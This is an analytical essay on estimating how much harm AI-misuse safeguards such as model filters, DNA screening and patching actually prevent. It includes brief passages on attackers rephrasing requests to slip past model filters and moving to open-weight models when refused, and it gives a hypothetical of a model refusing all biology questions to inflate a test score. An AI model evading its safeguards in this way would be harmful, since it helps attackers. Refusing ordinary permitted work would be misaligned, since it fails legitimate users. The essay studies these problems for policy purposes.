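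Nobody will be able to check these forecasts against the rate of epidemics for a very long time, but the forecasters' judgement can be checked on related questions. Most of them thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025.

Forecasters underestimated how quickly models would pass written tests, but a later survey found that they overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median prediction was that 27 per cent of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. Virologists predicted 40 per cent and were the least accurate.

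These errors are a reason to expect large mistakes in the forecasts, though the forecasts still have some value. Individual estimates of the yearly chance of a major human-caused outbreak also varied widely. A quarter of the respondents put it at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. After 65 of them learned the trial's results, their median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and their views moved closer together. These changes may reflect better information, but Parry and colleagues also showed them one another's forecasts, which can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

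The respondents also considered a future trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent succeeded without it. Their median forecast of a major outbreak rose to 0.7 per cent, so they expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that removed all of that uplift would cut the total risk by a little over half, not by four-fifths, because some outbreaks would happen without AI and laboratory success is only one part of an attack.

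### Building an estimate from its parts

A single-number forecast can hide why people disagree. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead breaks down the risk that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with a given educational background by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would cause an epidemic.

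Righetti estimates the yearly risk at 0.15 per cent without further AI progress (90 per cent interval: 0.02 to 1.4 per cent). His estimate rises to 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13 per cent) if AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus and helps attackers plan. Eleven reviewers gave lower median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent respectively. These figures are similar to the Forecasting Research Institute's, but they aren't independent confirmation, because the institute helped to run Righetti's survey.

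A trial can estimate how many graduates could make a virus with AI's help. The share who would try is much harder to estimate because it is so small. Righetti puts it below one in a million per year for every group. If the true figure is ten times smaller than an estimate, the risk and the benefit of every safeguard against it are also ten times smaller.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a more formal version of this process. Experts estimate a range for how much each level of AI capability would change each part of a risk model, and experienced forecasters then question their reasoning. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect and update, but the estimates are still judgements. More detailed models can also look more certain than they are, because multiplying several rough guesses produces a precise-looking number.

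### Users who go elsewhere

Even a perfect measure of what a safeguard blocks would not show how much harm it prevents, because blocked users can try something else. A simple formula separates the two:

effect = s × b × n

Here *s* is the share of the total risk that passes through the protected model, *b* is the share of that risk that the safeguard blocks, and *n* is the share of blocked users who find no alternative. The formula gives the fraction of the total risk that the safeguard removes. The example below uses invented values for a closed model before and after someone publishes an open-weight model of equal ability.

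| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that passes through the protected model (*s*) | 60% | 30% |
| Share blocked (*b*) | 80% | 80% |
| Blocked users with no alternative (*n*) | 75% | 10% |
| Total risk removed | 36% | 2.4% |

The safeguard works equally well on both dates and would score the same on a test like AISI's. But by the second date, half the attackers who would have used the closed model go straight to the open one, and most of those the safeguard blocks switch to it too. The safeguard's effect falls to a fifteenth of what it was. Total risk has probably risen, so 2.4 per cent of the new total may be slightly more harm than 2.4 per cent of the old.

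Testers can estimate *b*, but *s* and *n* depend on the choices of unidentified attackers. Suppose a developer knows that its safeguard blocks exactly 80 per cent of misuse. If *s* and *n* could each be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, the safeguard removes between 7 and 65 per cent of the total risk.

The formula is deliberately crude because it treats every alternative as either useless or as good as the original, whereas a weaker open-weight model may provide half the help. Some people will give up at the first refusal even if an alternative is free, and others will never learn how to run one. For these reasons, *n* may stay well above zero after an open release. It can also be near zero before the release. When Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, attackers could already download a DeepSeek model that scored higher on Moonshot's own hacking test.

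Because a model-level safeguard mostly delays misuse, an estimate of its effect should include how long the effect lasts. A 36 per cent reduction in risk for five months is not equivalent to a permanent one.

The same formula applies to DNA screening, except that the alternatives are bench-top machines and suppliers that don't screen, rather than open-weight models. The 97 per cent detection rate for redesigned toxins measures only *b*. If most rejected customers could easily order elsewhere, even perfect detection would prevent little.

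### Attackers who change their methods

Developers test safeguards against attacks they know about or can invent. Once a safeguard is in use, attackers drop the methods that fail and keep those that work, so the average attack becomes harder to stop. An unchanged filter might block 95 per cent of attacks in its first month and 60 per cent in its sixth.

Records from real use can be ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose a developer's filter blocks 1,000 requests about pathogens in January and 100 in June. The number could have fallen because the filter discouraged people from asking, because they moved to another model, or because they learned to phrase requests in ways the filter misses.

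Regular tests with new, disguised requests can help distinguish these explanations. If the filter still catches almost all the test requests in June, evasion is a less likely explanation for the fall. The requests have to change each time, because a developer that sees the same ones repeatedly can tune its filter to catch them.

Decoys give a separate count of attempted attacks. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attacks on PHP before anyone had published the flaws those attacks used, whether or not the attacks would have worked on a real server. Biological suppliers have no equally good way to count attempts. They could record suspicious orders, but an order for dangerous DNA usually comes from a legitimate researcher, and someone planning an attack may never place one.

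### Several measures at once

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial, says developers generally use several layers of technical safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard can prevent an actor from using AI to try to develop weapons, and recommends combining limits on access with screening of materials, detection of misuse and deterrence. Combining safeguards gives better protection than relying on one, but makes the effect of each harder to measure.

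Suppose model filters would stop half of all attackers and DNA screening would also stop half. If the two work independently, a quarter of attackers get past both, and removing either one doubles that share. But if both stop the same half, perhaps because those attackers are the least skilled, half still get through. Removing either measure then changes nothing, so an evaluator who studied them one at a time could conclude that each was useless. A government that removed both on that basis would double the number of attackers who succeed.

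Introducing measures at different times in different places would help to separate their effects. This is practical for software updates, which a company can send to one random group of users before another, but much less useful for preventing pandemics. If a developer left a random half of its accounts without a biological filter, an attacker blocked on one account could open another that might be unfiltered, and an epidemic caused by the experiment would affect everyone.

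### Success that looks like a false alarm

When a safeguard works, the feared event doesn't happen, and people may decide that the danger was never serious. The PHP emergency of October 2026 could easily leave that impression, because Sophos withdrew its report of a successful break-in. Quick precautions may have prevented serious damage, or the flaws may have been too hard to exploit. A university that took its website offline can't tell from its own experience whether the precaution was necessary.

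Officials can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a useless programme with preventing a disaster. If a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 77 per cent chance that it won't happen in the next five years even if nobody does anything. Years without a disaster therefore encourage both supporters and critics of a safeguard to keep the views they started with.

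Near misses are more informative. If a DNA supplier turns someone away and police later find that the person had detailed plans for an attack, that is evidence that the threat was real and the check was useful. Such cases are rare, though, and governments may keep them secret, so the public may hear mostly about failures, which are harder to hide.

### Comparing safeguards

Some safeguards are much easier to evaluate than others. The entries in the last column are judgements about how much an evaluator would still have to assume to estimate harm prevented from the count.

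| Safeguard | What evaluators can count | How soon | Comparison | Distance from harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Test attacks blocked; hours experts need to get past them | Hours to weeks | The same model without them | Far, because blocked users may go elsewhere and most would never cause harm |
| Managed access | Flaws that approved users find and fix | Weeks to months | Similar organisations without access | Moderate for fixes; far for misuse avoided |
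| Patching | Machines updated; break-ins through the flaw | Days to months | Machines without the update | Near for common attacks; far for rare disasters |
| DNA screening | Test orders caught; share of suppliers that screen | Days for a software test; years for wide adoption | Older software or suppliers that don't screen | Far, because malicious orders are extremely rare |
| Medical countermeasures | Supplies in stock; infections in a trial | Weeks for supplies; months to years for a trial | People who receive a placebo or different equipment | Near for an existing disease; far for an unknown one |

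Patching comes closest to the vaccine trial because attacks are frequent and many machines lack any given update. If attackers break into 30 of 1,000 unpatched servers and 2 of 1,000 patched ones, the update has probably helped. But organisations that patch quickly may also have better passwords and more security staff, so a simple comparison can exaggerate the benefit. Sending an update to a random tenth of users first would avoid that problem, although everyone else would have to wait.

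The effect of safeguards is easier to measure in cybersecurity than in biosecurity, mainly because cyberattacks cause many small harms as well as a few possible large ones. This advantage disappears for the worst attacks. Counting ordinary break-ins shows little about whether patches have prevented a national power failure, which may happen no more often than a biological catastrophe.

Managed access can both help defenders and prevent attacks, and the two effects need separate evidence. The number of flaws that Project Glasswing's members repaired partly measures the help to defenders. There is no comparable record of any attacks that Anthropic prevented by withholding Mythos Preview from everyone else. An evaluator would need to know who would have misused the model and what they would have used instead, which raises the same problem of estimating *s* and *n*.

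Medical countermeasures are easy to test when the disease is already spreading. For a future pathogen, researchers can measure how well a mask filters particles or how quickly a city distributes supplies in a drill. These are good tests because masks and supply distribution would have to work in a real outbreak. But they don't show how often such an outbreak will happen or whether people will wear the masks.

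### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Despite these difficulties, one could argue that a government doesn't need an exact answer. If a capability will spread in a few months, a rough estimate today is more useful than a good one next year. Hong and colleagues' trial supports that argument. It took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that worked on it, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

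The results appeared in February 2026. If open-weight models lagged as far behind in biology as in hacking, by then they had matched Claude Opus 4, one of the models participants used. In that case, a developer that waited for the results before starting work on safeguards would have missed the whole adaptation buffer.

METR recommends that companies build and test safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Filters for biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and using them early gives developers time to reduce how often the filters block harmless scientific questions. METR also wants a large trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict well what people can do in a laboratory.

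More frequent trials look affordable. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, and METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million in government funding, according to *Silicon meets DNA*, although the lab also has to pay for other research. METR's proposal works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards when a trial finds a problem, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

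Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on how much the safeguard costs. Suppose AI adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and a safeguard removes between 7 and 65 per cent of that extra risk for six months. The safeguard would prevent between about four and 320 expected deaths. Righetti's figures imply a value of roughly $8 million per death prevented, so the benefit is between $30 million and $2.7 billion.

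Anywhere in that range, a $10 million filter is worth having and a $10 billion restriction is not. For a $500 million measure, the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows well. More research could change that decision, so it is valuable if it can finish in time. The range would be higher if the epidemic could kill millions, so even the easy cases depend on assumptions that people should state openly.

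Rough estimates are more useful for comparing similar measures than for comparing different ones. If two safeguards against the same biological attack cost the same, and one removes 30 per cent of the risk and the other 10 per cent, the first is better whether the yearly risk is 0.1 or 1 per cent. The yearly risk is the most uncertain number, and this comparison doesn't depend on it. But a government choosing between protecting hospitals from hackers and protecting them from a pandemic needs to know how the two risks compare.

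The people who estimate a safeguard's effect may also benefit from a particular result. A developer can assume that attackers have good alternatives when it wants to release a model, which makes withholding it look pointless, and assume the opposite when it wants credit for its filters. Righetti put the model behind his estimate online so that readers could change his assumptions and see how the result changed, which makes selective assumptions easier to notice. Deciding in advance which results would lead to stronger safeguards, as METR suggests, also helps, because people may be tempted to reinterpret an inconvenient finding.

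### The pull of easy numbers

Quick measurements are especially attractive when there is a deadline. Developers can report a filter's score within days, while a ministry that improves hospital ventilation may have nothing comparable to show until the next epidemic. If the filter and the ventilation compete for the same money, the filter has an advantage unrelated to how many people it would protect.

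People can also improve a safeguard's score without improving protection. A model that refuses every question about biology would block all misuse in a test, but it would be useless to medical students and might drive them to a less protected model. If success is measured by the number of flaws a scanner finds, people have a reason to keep scanning even when maintainers can't keep up with the repairs, as happened in Project Glasswing.

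Evaluators can often get better counts by measuring something closer to the harm. For patching, they could measure the share of machines running the fixed version. For DNA screening, they could send disguised test orders to every supplier they can find, including those that have never promised to screen, and record how many would ship them. For masks, they could run a drill to time how long delivery to hospital staff takes. Each of these takes more work than counting what a safeguard's owner already records, and none measures lives saved.

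Preferring the safeguards whose effects are hardest to measure would be an overcorrection. An untested stockpile may contain expired masks, and an emergency plan may depend on staff who have left. Anyone seeking funding for such a safeguard should be able to name an observation that would show it had failed, even if none could show how many deaths it had prevented.
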